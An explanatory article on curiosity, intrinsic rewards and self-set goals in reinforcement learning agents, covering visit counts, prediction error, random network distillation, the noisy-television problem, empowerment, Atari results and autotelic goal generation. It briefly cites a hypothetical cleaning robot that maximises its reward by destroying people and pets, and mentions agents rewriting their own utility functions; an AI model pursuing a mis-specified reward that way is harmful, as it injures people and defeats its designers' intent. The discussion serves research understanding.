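# Curiosity and self-set goals in learning agents: do they escape a built-in reward program?

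## What is a built-in reward, and what would it mean to escape one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that follows its actions. In most systems a designer writes the rule that produces this number, such as one point for a won game or a small penalty for each second a robot takes to cross a room. Some researchers build programs that run on something else, such as a reward for meeting the unexpected, or goals that the program makes up as it learns. Researchers disagree about what this changes. One side holds that such a program has no fixed scheme of reward and punishment. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, "abandon the idea of reward maximization" in favour of an agent that spreads itself over as many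 different actions and situations as it can. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, goes further and argues that a program able to think could have no predetermined objective at all. The other side replies that curiosity is itself a built-in reward scheme. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* classes curiosity as an engineered reward, and *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) writes out the principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues as a reward function that the agent maximises. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues would probably not object, since their own equations contain a reward function, which they call intrinsic.

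### How reward trains an agent

An agent is a system that observes its environment, acts on it, and changes its behaviour through learning. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens, and training pushes the agent to increase that number. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard formal model of this setup, the Markov decision process, which has five parts: the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to another, the probabilities of the starting states, and the reward function. Arguments about an agent's freedom quickly become arguments about its reward function because it is the only part that makes one thing more worth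 doing than another. The agent normally has no access to the function itself and receives only the numbers for the steps it takes.

An agent that grabbed the largest reward at every step would do badly wherever good results take time. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with the later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

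Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Most environments are partly random, so the target is the average return under a given policy, called the expected discounted reward.

Suppose a delivery robot can either drop its parcel at the nearest door for 3 points and stop, or cross a hall (0 points), climb a ramp (−1, for the battery it drains) and deliver to an office upstairs (10). With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the long route returns $0 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times 10 = 7.2$, so it is better than the nearest door. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it returns only $0 - 0.5 + 2.5 = 2$, so the nearest door is better. The best choice changes even though the reward function stays the same, so the designer builds in both the reward function and the discount factor.

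The robot has to discover all this by trying. A classical method, temporal difference learning, keeps an estimate $\hat V$ of the return from each state and corrects it after every step by the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

where $s$ is the state the agent left and $s'$ the one it reached. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot's estimates are 5 at the start of the long route and 8 at the foot of the ramp. Crossing the hall earns nothing, so $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 8 - 5 = 2.2$. The start was better than the estimate, and the 5 moves up a little. After enough deliveries it settles near 7.2.

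### The goal and the number that measures it

What a reward function measures can differ from what its designer wanted. *Reward is not enough* (2022) describes a robot that maximises cleanliness. The robot could do best by destroying every source of mess, including utensils, pets, children and their parents. The designer wanted a clean home with people in it, but the reward function measured only dirt. Designers can write constraints into the function, as the paper acknowledges, but a person outside the system has to think of them first.

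A strong tradition in the field nevertheless treats goals and rewards as interchangeable. The reward hypothesis, associated with the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field would do better to relax this assumption. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify exactly when the hypothesis holds. As *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) summarises the result, an agent's preferences must satisfy five axioms: completeness (they cover every pair of options), transitivity (they form no cycles), independence, continuity, and a condition on timing called temporal $\gamma$-indifference. If preferences break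 any of the five, no reward function of the standard kind fits them.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all five conditions, some reward function represents them. The theorem shows that an observer could describe the agent as maximising a reward, but it leaves open whether anything inside the agent computes that reward.

For agents with many goals, Colas and colleagues define a goal more precisely, as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$. Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates of a point in a maze or the phrase "find a red object", and $R_g$ is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards that goal. In *Subjective functions* (2025), the psychologist Samuel Gershman uses the simplest case, where $R_g$ is 1 when the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise.

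Under this definition, choosing a goal means choosing a reward function. So an agent with self-set goals, which it generates or selects during learning, still learns from reward. In the standard multi-goal set-up, engineers fix the goals beforehand and supply a reward function for each. Colas and colleagues reserve the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate both their goals and their learning signals, and so determine for themselves whether they have reached a goal.

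### Extrinsic, intrinsic and innate

The idea that behaviour might need no external reward came from psychology. In the 1940s Clark Hull explained behaviour by drives to reduce bodily deficits such as hunger or pain. This explained exploration poorly. Harry Harlow found in 1950 that monkeys would work at complex puzzles with no outside incentive, and some researchers responded by adding drives to manipulate things and to explore. In *Intrinsically motivated machines*, Kaplan and Oudeyer recount Robert White's 1959 objection that the tendency to explore is never satiated and does not seem to come from a bodily deficit. Daniel Berlyne observed that the most rewarding situations were those of intermediate novelty, between the familiar and the completely new. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan emphasised feelings of competence and self-determination. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the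 Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, adopt Deci and Ryan's definition of intrinsic motivation as doing something for its inherent satisfaction and not for a separable consequence.

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described one of the first computer systems with a form of artificial curiosity. Kaplan and Oudeyer point out that systems of this type are technically still reinforcement learning, but the machine generates the rewards instead of the experimenter supplying them. By 2004 Andrew Barto and colleagues were writing of "intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning". Many designers combine the two sources of reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common method in which the agent's reward is a weighted sum of an extrinsic and an intrinsic part, with one coefficient to set the balance.

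For a machine, extrinsic reward is given for a result in the environment that someone else specified, such as points in a game. Intrinsic reward depends on what the agent knows or can do. It might measure surprise or learning progress, which is the rate at which the agent's predictions or skills improve. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mathematically define a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the transition probabilities, so that it can change as the agent learns, and extrinsic if it depends on neither. The delivery robot's 10 points are extrinsic by this definition because the thousandth delivery earns as much as the first. A reward for surprise at seeing the upstairs office would shrink as the office became familiar.

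A motivation can arise inside the body and still count as extrinsic. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of hunger. Hunger is an internal signal, but the search for food it sets off is extrinsically motivated because the outcome that matters comes from the environment. In the journal version of the survey, they also compare two students with the same mathematics homework, one who does it because it is interesting and one who does it for the grade. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* also classes food and the avoidance of pain as extrinsic. Usage varies, however. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a reward as intrinsic if the agent can compute it purely from what it observes during its lifetime, which would presumably include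 a robot's reading of its own battery.

An innate reward is a reward response that an animal or human has without learning it, such as pleasure in sweetness or aversion to pain. Human curiosity may well be both innate and intrinsic, since "innate" refers to where a reward came from and "intrinsic" refers to what goes into it. Salge and colleagues describe curiosity as a mechanism that evolution selected because it raised fitness on average, and that then causes behaviour by itself, even behaviour that harms survival when circumstances change.

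In a machine, a reward for prediction error is intrinsic because of what goes into it, and it is also built in because a designer wrote the formula. Much of the dispute arises because some people consider only the first fact and others only the second.

### Three layers of a learning agent

The phrase "fixed program" also lumps together three parts of an agent that can vary separately: what it currently pursues, the rule that selects what to pursue, and the learning rule. Kaplan and Oudeyer placed a four-legged robot on a play mat among toys, beside a second robot that could answer its calls, and set it no task. At any moment the robot was pursuing something, such as biting a toy elephant's ear. Its selection rule was to turn to the kind of situation in which prediction error should fall fastest. Its learning rule updated its predictions after each outcome and so changed its behaviour. During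 a run of about half a day, the robot's pursuits changed from biting to bashing to calling at the other robot, while the selection rule and the learning rule stayed as Kaplan and Oudeyer had written them.

Gershman formalizes much the same division. In his model, a "meta-policy" picks a goal $g$ based on the agent's internal state, the agent pursues $g$ with the reward $R_g$, and updates are made by temporal difference learning. He contrasts this with the older options framework, in which an agent chooses among extended actions but always has the same reward function. Choosing which patch to forage in fits the options framework, but he argues that deciding to have a baby does not, because it radically changes what a person finds rewarding.

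A critic who calls a curious robot just as programmed as a chess engine could therefore mean either of two things. The critic may mean that the robot's selection rule is fixed, so that it always ranks its options by the same formula. If such a rule ranks goals or outcomes and nothing the agent learns can alter it, it is the agent's top-level rule. Or the critic may mean that the code that turns experience into new behaviour never changes. This charge is much less damaging, since it would apply to almost any learner one could build, however freely it chose its goals.

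Even the learning rule is not always fixed. In meta-learning, an outer loop of training adjusts the measure that the inner learner minimises, or the learning algorithm itself. Without some constraint, the learned measure could become meaningless, for instance by giving every output the maximum reward. Gershman notes that designers typically prevent this by tying the outer loop to some objective measure of task performance. The system then still has a fixed objective, but it is in the outer loop.

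### Four senses of escape

"Escaping a built-in reward" can mean at least four things, and a claim that is plausible in one sense may be wild in another.

1. No reward names a particular task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with zero task reward, and it learned to steady itself and walk about, sometimes jumping or spinning.
2. The designer did not list the goals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent, built on a language model, that had to generate its own goals in an open-ended environment.
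3. Learning changes the rule that chooses goals. Imagine an agent that starts out choosing whatever is newest to it and that comes, through its own learning, to choose whatever other agents find useful.
4. The agent can weigh its final goal and drop it. Deutsch's example is a general intelligence that has learned to win at chess and decides in mid-game to play for the most interesting continuation.

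A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means. Agents can easily drop a means, and often do, while keeping the same final goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* treats a bacterium's regulation of its temperature and acidity as a means to one final goal, persisting long enough to replicate. The bacterium could switch from one of these activities to another without changing that goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) draw a similar distinction for agents that can rewrite their own code. Such an agent might change its policy or its utility function, which it uses to score possible futures. If it changes only its policy, the new policy can still serve the old final goal.

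The goal-choosing rule could also change without the agent weighing anything. It might drift as a side effect of training, much as a person's tastes drift. The agent would then have escaped in the sense that its rule had changed, but it would still fall short of Deutsch's chess player, who considers the aim of winning and sets it aside. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, holds that an open-ended intelligence must be able to keep transforming its own structure of purposes, and that a fixed set of values cannot sustain open-endedness even if the architecture around it is adaptive.

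An agent can also satisfy one of the four senses without satisfying the one before it. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), another unreviewed preprint, proposes an agent with five layers of goals, listed here from the top: an immutable safety constitution, a founding mission, the owner's goal, an improvement goal that the agent derives from experience, and the task of the moment. When the owner sets no new goal, the agent may derive a subgoal that nobody wrote down. The subgoal must have measurable success criteria and a limit on time or budget, be reversible, and give the agent no new permissions. The mission is specified from the start, and any change to it needs the owner's approval.

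## How does curiosity take the place of a task reward?

Curiosity-driven agents are the clearest candidates for escape in the first sense, in which no reward is tied to a particular task. The designer replaces all or part of the extrinsic reward with an intrinsic one and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

Engineers wanted agents to be curious because some tasks rarely give rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player crosses a series of chambers full of traps to collect keys and jewels. Random button presses earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). An agent that learns from the score alone has almost nothing to learn from, so a bonus for reaching somewhere new gives it feedback in the meantime.

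### Counting visits

The simplest bonus shrinks with the number of times the agent has been in a state:

$$r^{i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and the superscript marks the reward as intrinsic. The reward is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that some researchers have used $1/n$ instead, which reduces the reward for the hundredth visit to 0.01. By choosing the formula, the designer decides how quickly the agent stops seeking out familiar states.

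The designer also has to decide what counts as the same state. This is easy in a maze of a hundred squares. In a video game, two images of the same room differ if an enemy has moved by a pixel, so most states occur at most once and nearly every moment brings the full bonus. Bellemare and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with pseudo-counts. Their agent estimates how probable each image is and derives a count from how much that estimate changes after each new image. An image the agent has never seen can then have a count above zero if it resembles earlier ones. The designer's choice of estimator determines which images count as similar.

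### Rewarding prediction error

In a second family of formulas, the agent uses a forward model to predict what will follow from an action, and the reward is the size of the prediction error. As the model improves in one part of the world, the reward there falls, and the agent gets more reward elsewhere. A designer could apply the same measure to whole goals instead of single steps.

Raw pixels are a poor target for the agent's predictions. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict where each leaf will go, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect what it can do. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to be curious only about what it controls or what affects it.

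To get this they train another network, the inverse model, on a side puzzle. The network sees the view before and after a step and has to work out which action the agent took. The position of a wall helps with this puzzle and the position of a leaf does not, so the network should learn features that keep the wall and drop the leaf. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of features for state $s$ and $\hat\phi$ is the forward model's prediction of it, the reward is

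$$r^{i}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling factor. The designers fixed the squared error, the scaling factor, the side puzzle, and the set of actions on which the puzzle depends (four in one of their games and fourteen in another).

Pathak and colleagues tested the agent in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, the curious agent always solved the task, while an agent without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs. The researchers also replaced the curiosity signal with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the goal. This rules out the possibility that any fluctuating bonus would have been enough.

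They then removed all of the game's rewards. In Super Mario Bros. the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level on curiosity alone and learned to kill or dodge enemies on the way. It got no further because crossing a pit at 38% of the level takes a sequence of 15 to 20 exact key presses.

### The coin-flip screen

Rewarding prediction error has a flaw, because it can keep drawing an agent to something it can't learn to predict. Suppose an agent can visit two places. One has a screen showing random coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The other is a room that follows rules the agent can learn. The best prediction for the screen is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of $(1 - 0.5)^2 = (0 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$ however the coin lands, and more experience will never reduce it. In the room, the error falls over four visits from 0.25 to 0.12, 0.05 and 0.01.

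One agent receives the error itself as its reward. Another receives its learning progress, which is the drop in error since the previous visit.

| Visit | Screen: error | Screen: progress | Room: error | Room: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The two places give the prediction-error agent equal reward on the first visit, and after that the screen always gives more. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the screen forever returns $0.25/(1-0.9) = 2.5$, while four visits to the room return about 0.41. The agent therefore settles at the screen, which is the best choice under the formula and not a failure of training.

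The learning-progress agent gets no reward at the screen and a total of 0.24 from the room, so it leaves the screen. Once it has nothing left to learn in the room, its reward there also drops to almost zero, and any other place where it can still learn gives more reward.

The example slightly favors the learning-progress agent, since it begins with the best prediction for the screen. An agent that started out 90% sure of heads would have an average error of 0.41, and its progress would total 0.16 as it learned that the coin is fair. So it would watch the screen for a while too, but would stop once it had learned this.

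Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment about an agent watching a television that shows static. Rewards based on visit counts have the same weakness if each burst of static is treated as a new state. On the coin screen, though, these rewards soon shrink, because there are only two pictures and the count for each rises quickly.

### Asking a question with a fixed answer

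Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can go wrong: the agent has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to predict it, or training failed to find a good model. Only the first indicates that a place is new to the agent. Their method, random network distillation, changes what the agent predicts so that randomness and missing information no longer cause errors.

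They take a neural network, set its weights at random and freeze it. It turns any image $x$ into a meaningless but fixed list of numbers, $f(x)$. A second network, $\hat f$, trains on the images the agent meets and tries to produce the same list. The reward is the remaining error:

$$r^{i} = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The agent no longer has to predict what happens next, so it does not matter if the next event is random. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same image. At the coin-flip screen, the second network would soon match the frozen network's outputs for both pictures, and the reward would vanish.

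A powerful enough learner might copy the frozen network perfectly, and then no image would seem new. Burda and colleagues checked this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the second network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then tested it on new examples of that digit. Its error fell steadily as the number of examples rose, so at least in this test the error tracked novelty. Here the designers fix an arbitrary network that they never train, and that network determines which images count as alike.

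### Rewarding improvement

Rewarding learning progress is a much older remedy than random network distillation. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) dates his system that rewarded prediction error to 1990 and the one that rewarded expected improvement to 1991. He illustrates the idea with red boxes that each hold a new but learnable pattern and blue boxes that hold noise. An agent rewarded only for improvement has to learn to open the next red box.

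His general version replaces prediction with compression. In Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, the agent stores everything it has observed and keeps trying to find a shorter program that reproduces the record. The reward is the number of bits it saves:

$$r^{i} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

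Here $h$ is the history so far, and $C(p,h)$ is the length of the program $p$ that encodes it. White noise has no shorter description, so it gives the agent no reward. Sitting in the dark gives none either, because the observations compress very well from the start and leave nothing to improve.

The old and new programs must be tested on the same history. Otherwise an agent could earn a reward without learning anything, just by walking from a noisy room into a dark one, where its error would be lower. Kaplan and Oudeyer's robot on the play mat used a related rule.

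The designer still has to decide what counts toward the reward and by how much. Schmidhuber offers one measure that counts only the length of the program and another that also counts its running time, with each halving of the time worth one bit. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) starts with a learning-progress reward and subtracts separately weighted penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering. An agent with a large penalty for computing would presumably avoid a hard subject even if it could eventually have learned it.

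### Information gain and empowerment

Information gain measures learning by how far the agent's beliefs move. Suppose the agent holds a probability for each possible model $\theta$ of its world, and then sees some data $D$. As Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define it, the information gain is the divergence between the beliefs after the data and the beliefs before:

$$IG = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(\theta)}$$

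They write it for continuous models, and the sum is the version for a finite list. Say an agent finds a lever and thinks it equally likely that the lever always opens a door or never does. The first pull shows which is true, so the agent gains $1 \times \log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. It gains nothing from a second pull. An agent that already knows a coin is fair also gains nothing from watching it land, however surprising each flip is.

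This is probably the cleanest definition of curiosity, but it requires the most computation. The agent has to maintain probabilities over all the models it considers, and for images it has to use approximations that are slow and scale badly. The designer supplies both the list of possible models and their initial probabilities, so the agent can never gain information about a possibility the designer left out.

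Empowerment rewards control instead of knowledge. Belikov gives the standard definition:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid S = s)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the agent's action $A$ carries about the next state $S'$. In the middle of an open grid, moving up, down, left or right leads to four different squares, so empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, if walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was, only three outcomes are possible and empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. Random flips on a screen add nothing to empowerment because the agent's actions don't influence them.

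In practice, an agent can estimate this with an inverse model like the one Pathak and colleagues used. The reward is $\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $q$ is the probability the inverse model assigns to the action taken and $\pi$ is the probability the policy assigned to it beforehand. In the middle of the grid, a random policy gives each action a probability of 0.25. The inverse model can identify the action with certainty from the move, so the reward is again 2 bits.

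Unlike the curiosity formulas, empowerment does not fade with familiarity, so the middle of the grid scores as high on the thousandth visit as on the first. An agent could therefore stay in a small area from which it can reach many states and never explore further. Which places score highly also depends heavily on the actions and sensors the designer gives the agent, and on whether empowerment is calculated over one step or more.

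### Fifty-four environments without a score

By 2018 it was clear that a curiosity bonus could help an agent collect a sparse reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested agents with curiosity as their only reward. They used 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks (a juggler and a four-legged "ant") and two mazes. The reward was prediction error, and they used the game score only afterwards, to measure how well the agent had played.

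They also hid the signal that a game had ended from the agent, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every moment alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, losing the last life only returns the agent to an opening screen that it already predicts well.

The curious agent outscored an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the Atari games when it used learned features of the kind Pathak and colleagues used, and in 70% when it used features from a frozen random network. An appendix gives figures of about 71% and 67% for most of the training period. Random play is a weak baseline, yet the curious agent failed to beat it in at least a quarter of the games and could do worse in a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

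Some individual results were more striking than the averages. When Burda and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of Mario in parallel instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The simulated ant learned something like a walk. In two-player Pong, with both players driven by curiosity, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-television problem in any of these games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in a nine-room maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room, so the test combined curiosity with a task reward. Without curiosity the agent never found the goal, but with it the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. Then they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically,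 although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

This happened even with the learned features meant to screen out distractions. When Pathak and colleagues tested those features by covering 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the agent still got a perfect score. But the agent had no influence over that noise, whereas it does influence a television with a remote control, which may explain why the features did not screen the television out. Burda and colleagues similarly concluded that an agent that is itself the source of the randomness can keep rewarding itself without making progress.

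### Montezuma's Revenge

Two months later, "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms. With curiosity as its only reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a top score of 6,700 points. The agent did not sustain this performance, because it had no incentive to keep picking up objects and opening doors once the effects became repetitive.

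In the better-known experiment, agents also received the game score and averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm trained on the score alone. In a longer run, one agent visited all 24 rooms and once completed the level. Burda and colleagues believed their method was the first to beat average human performance without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

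For comparison, they ran an agent with the same set-up but a reward for errors in predicting the next state. It averaged 400 points, much worse than an agent with no curiosity bonus. By the end of training, it was moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to occasionally repeat the previous button press at random, so an agent near a doorway could not know whether its next step would carry it through. The doorway unintentionally had the same effect as the coin-flip screen.

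When an agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did this because dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience. The agent also could not plan ahead with its keys. The level has six doors but only four keys, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. A player therefore has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, but the reward for saving a key was too small to teach the agent this.

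Montezuma's Revenge was also one of the games that suited the method better. On Pitfall!, the agent scored −3 against a human average of 6,464, and on Private Eye it scored 8,666 against a human average of 69,571.

### What has changed since

These results are old, and part of the reasoning behind them is out of date. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and in 2018 Burda and colleagues still thought such methods needed too much computation to scale. Hou and colleagues have since measured learning progress with two networks. One is an ordinary forward model, and the other learns to predict how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the forward model's actual error after the update, both on a logarithmic scale.

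Hou and colleagues prove that comparing the current forward model with a single old copy, a more obvious design, can give a negative result even when the agent has gained information. They also prove that using the average expected error avoids this. Under their assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise it is at least a fixed multiple of the gain. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which seems a little strong, since a lower bound does not guarantee that more information always brings more reward.

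One test uses a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and fills the agent's observations with random numbers, like a television with a remote. Each agent's score is the share of possible positions and speeds it visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
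| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Coverage fell sharply with prediction error, as the coin-flip example would suggest. It also fell with random network distillation, perhaps because fresh random numbers are new inputs even when the correct prediction for each is fixed. Learning progress did better than disagreement among models, but the difference could easily be chance, since the results for learning progress varied by about 15 points. In the quiet version, three of the other methods that Hou and colleagues tried covered clearly more than learning progress did, so a method that is robust to noise may explore less in quiet environments.

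They also ran Montezuma's Revenge, with the game score included in the reward. Their agent achieved what they call non-trivial performance within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. They still describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

Other recent work offers proposals more than results. Csaky proposes agents whose single core objective is learning progress. Belikov doubts that one such objective is enough, because each can fail to sustain exploration in its own way. He proposes experiments in which limited resources would prevent an agent from staying in a comfortable routine.

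### Why games suit a curious agent

Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents score well on Atari games partly because of how the games are designed. Designers want to hold a player's attention, so they make new things appear as the player gets better, and they tend to give points for that progress. An agent that seeks novelty then collects points as a by-product, so the Atari results don't show that curiosity alone leads to competence.

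In Breakout, for example, every brick that disappears leaves a less familiar pattern on the screen and also earns points. Losing the last life restores the original wall of bricks, which the agent already knows. So the agent gets more novelty by hitting the ball and staying alive, which is also how a human wins. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to go through doors to reach unseen rooms, and collecting the keys to those doors earns points.

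Curiosity stops matching the task reward when the actions that earn points differ from those that lead to novelty. In the ordinary version of Pong, the agent's games grew longer while its score stopped improving, because it was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win. The simulated ant walked, but curiosity gave it no reason to follow the racetrack on which the task measures distance.

If someone rewrote Montezuma's Revenge to give a point for every second spent in the first room and none for anything else, an agent driven only by curiosity would behave exactly as before, because it never receives the score. It would now be one of the worst players by score, though still just as good at getting through doors. That skill matched the score in the original game because the designers made the game that way.

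Atari games are also visually simple. In the study of 54 environments, features from a frozen random network did almost as well as learned ones, and Burda and colleagues suggest that popular test games may be less visually sophisticated than people assume. Streets and kitchens, by contrast, are full of moving leaves and television screens, and nobody has arranged them so that finding something new also leads to something useful.

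### No task, but a formula

Agents that run on curiosity alone do escape in the first sense. The same reward led agents to play Breakout, juggle and do something like walking, though it is not defined in terms of bricks, balls or legs. Several of the best-known results don't qualify because the agents also received a task reward. The agent that scored 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge was also rewarded with the game score, and the agent in the maze with the television was rewarded for reaching the goal. The run that found 21 rooms does qualify, since it used only curiosity.

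These agents have a formula in place of the task, and Schmidhuber says so openly. He separates the goal from the means of achieving it, and describes the goal as "formally specified in terms of an algorithm for computing curiosity rewards". He also says he assumes from the outset that compressing one's history is good and should be done. The agent learns which actions serve that end.

The coin-flip screen example shows how much this approach leaves to the designer. The two agents can have the same world, body and learning algorithm, and differ only in that one is rewarded for its prediction error and the other for the drop in that error. That difference determines whether the agent keeps watching the screen. In all of this work, a researcher, not the agent, noticed the problem and changed the formula.

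## How can an agent make goals from rules it has just learned?

The agent that explored Montezuma's Revenge out of curiosity alone had no goals in the strict sense, because it earned reward for each unfamiliar image without representing any outcome to bring about. An autotelic agent sets itself an outcome, such as a door standing open, and earns reward by reaching it. It is therefore the natural candidate for escaping a built-in reward program in the second sense, where the designer did not list the goals, or the third, where learning changes the rule that chooses them.

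### The loop

Colas and colleagues give a general algorithm for such agents. The agent starts with an empty memory and then repeats six steps:

1. It observes the situation it is in.
2. It samples a goal from those it can represent.
3. It acts, using a policy that takes both the current state and the goal as input.
4. It stores what happened.
5. It scores the stored steps with its own goal-achievement function.
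6. It updates its policy from these scores. It may also update how it represents goals, how it judges success and how it samples the next goal.

Step 5 usually includes a trick called hindsight relabelling. If the agent was trying to reach the kitchen and ended up in the garden, it can score the same run as a success at reaching the garden. This lets the agent learn from failed attempts, and Colas and colleagues credit the trick with much of the recent interest in such agents.

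The agent can in principle learn every part of this loop, but in practice engineers supply most of it. In a typical maze or robot-arm task, they define goals as target coordinates, allow any point within reach, and count a goal as reached when the distance to it falls below a threshold. The agent learns only how to reach the targets and perhaps which ones to practise.

A few systems also learn to judge success. One method estimates how many steps separate any two images, so the agent can reward itself for getting closer to a target image. Another, IMAGINE, uses verbal descriptions of what the agent did while exploring to learn to tell whether a sentence is true of a situation.

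The range of goals is harder to extend. An agent that draws its goals from its past observations, or from a network trained on them, can only aim for outcomes similar to those it has already met. IMAGINE avoids this limit by recombining sentences it has learned into new ones, and Colas and colleagues report that this improved exploration and generalisation. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, give another reason to state goals in words. An agent whose goal is an image of the garden may fail because the sky has changed colour, which doesn't matter if the goal is the sentence "go to the garden".

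Colas and colleagues do not always keep to their strict definition of "autotelic". Elsewhere in their survey, they apply the word to any agent that selects its own goals, even if the goals and their rewards are supplied. Their example is Agent57, a system that picks a setting at the start of each training episode to balance extrinsic against intrinsic reward. Its designers never described this setting as a goal, but Colas and colleagues argue that it is one, and that Agent57 is autotelic, if we count the mechanism that picks the setting as part of the agent. Counting it that way doesn't change the program, so we can't tell from the label alone whether an agent has escaped its built-in rewards.

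### A key, a door and a new goal

Suppose an agent lives in a building with coloured doors and keys. It finds that a red key opens a red door but not a blue one, and that a blue key opens the blue door. If it learns the general rule that a key opens a door of its own colour, instead of storing three separate facts, it can predict what a green key will do before it has found one.

The agent can also use the rule to make a goal. It already has the words "open", "door", "key" and "hold" from earlier goals, and the rule connects keys to doors. It combines these into "open every door whose key I hold", a goal nobody has ever given it.

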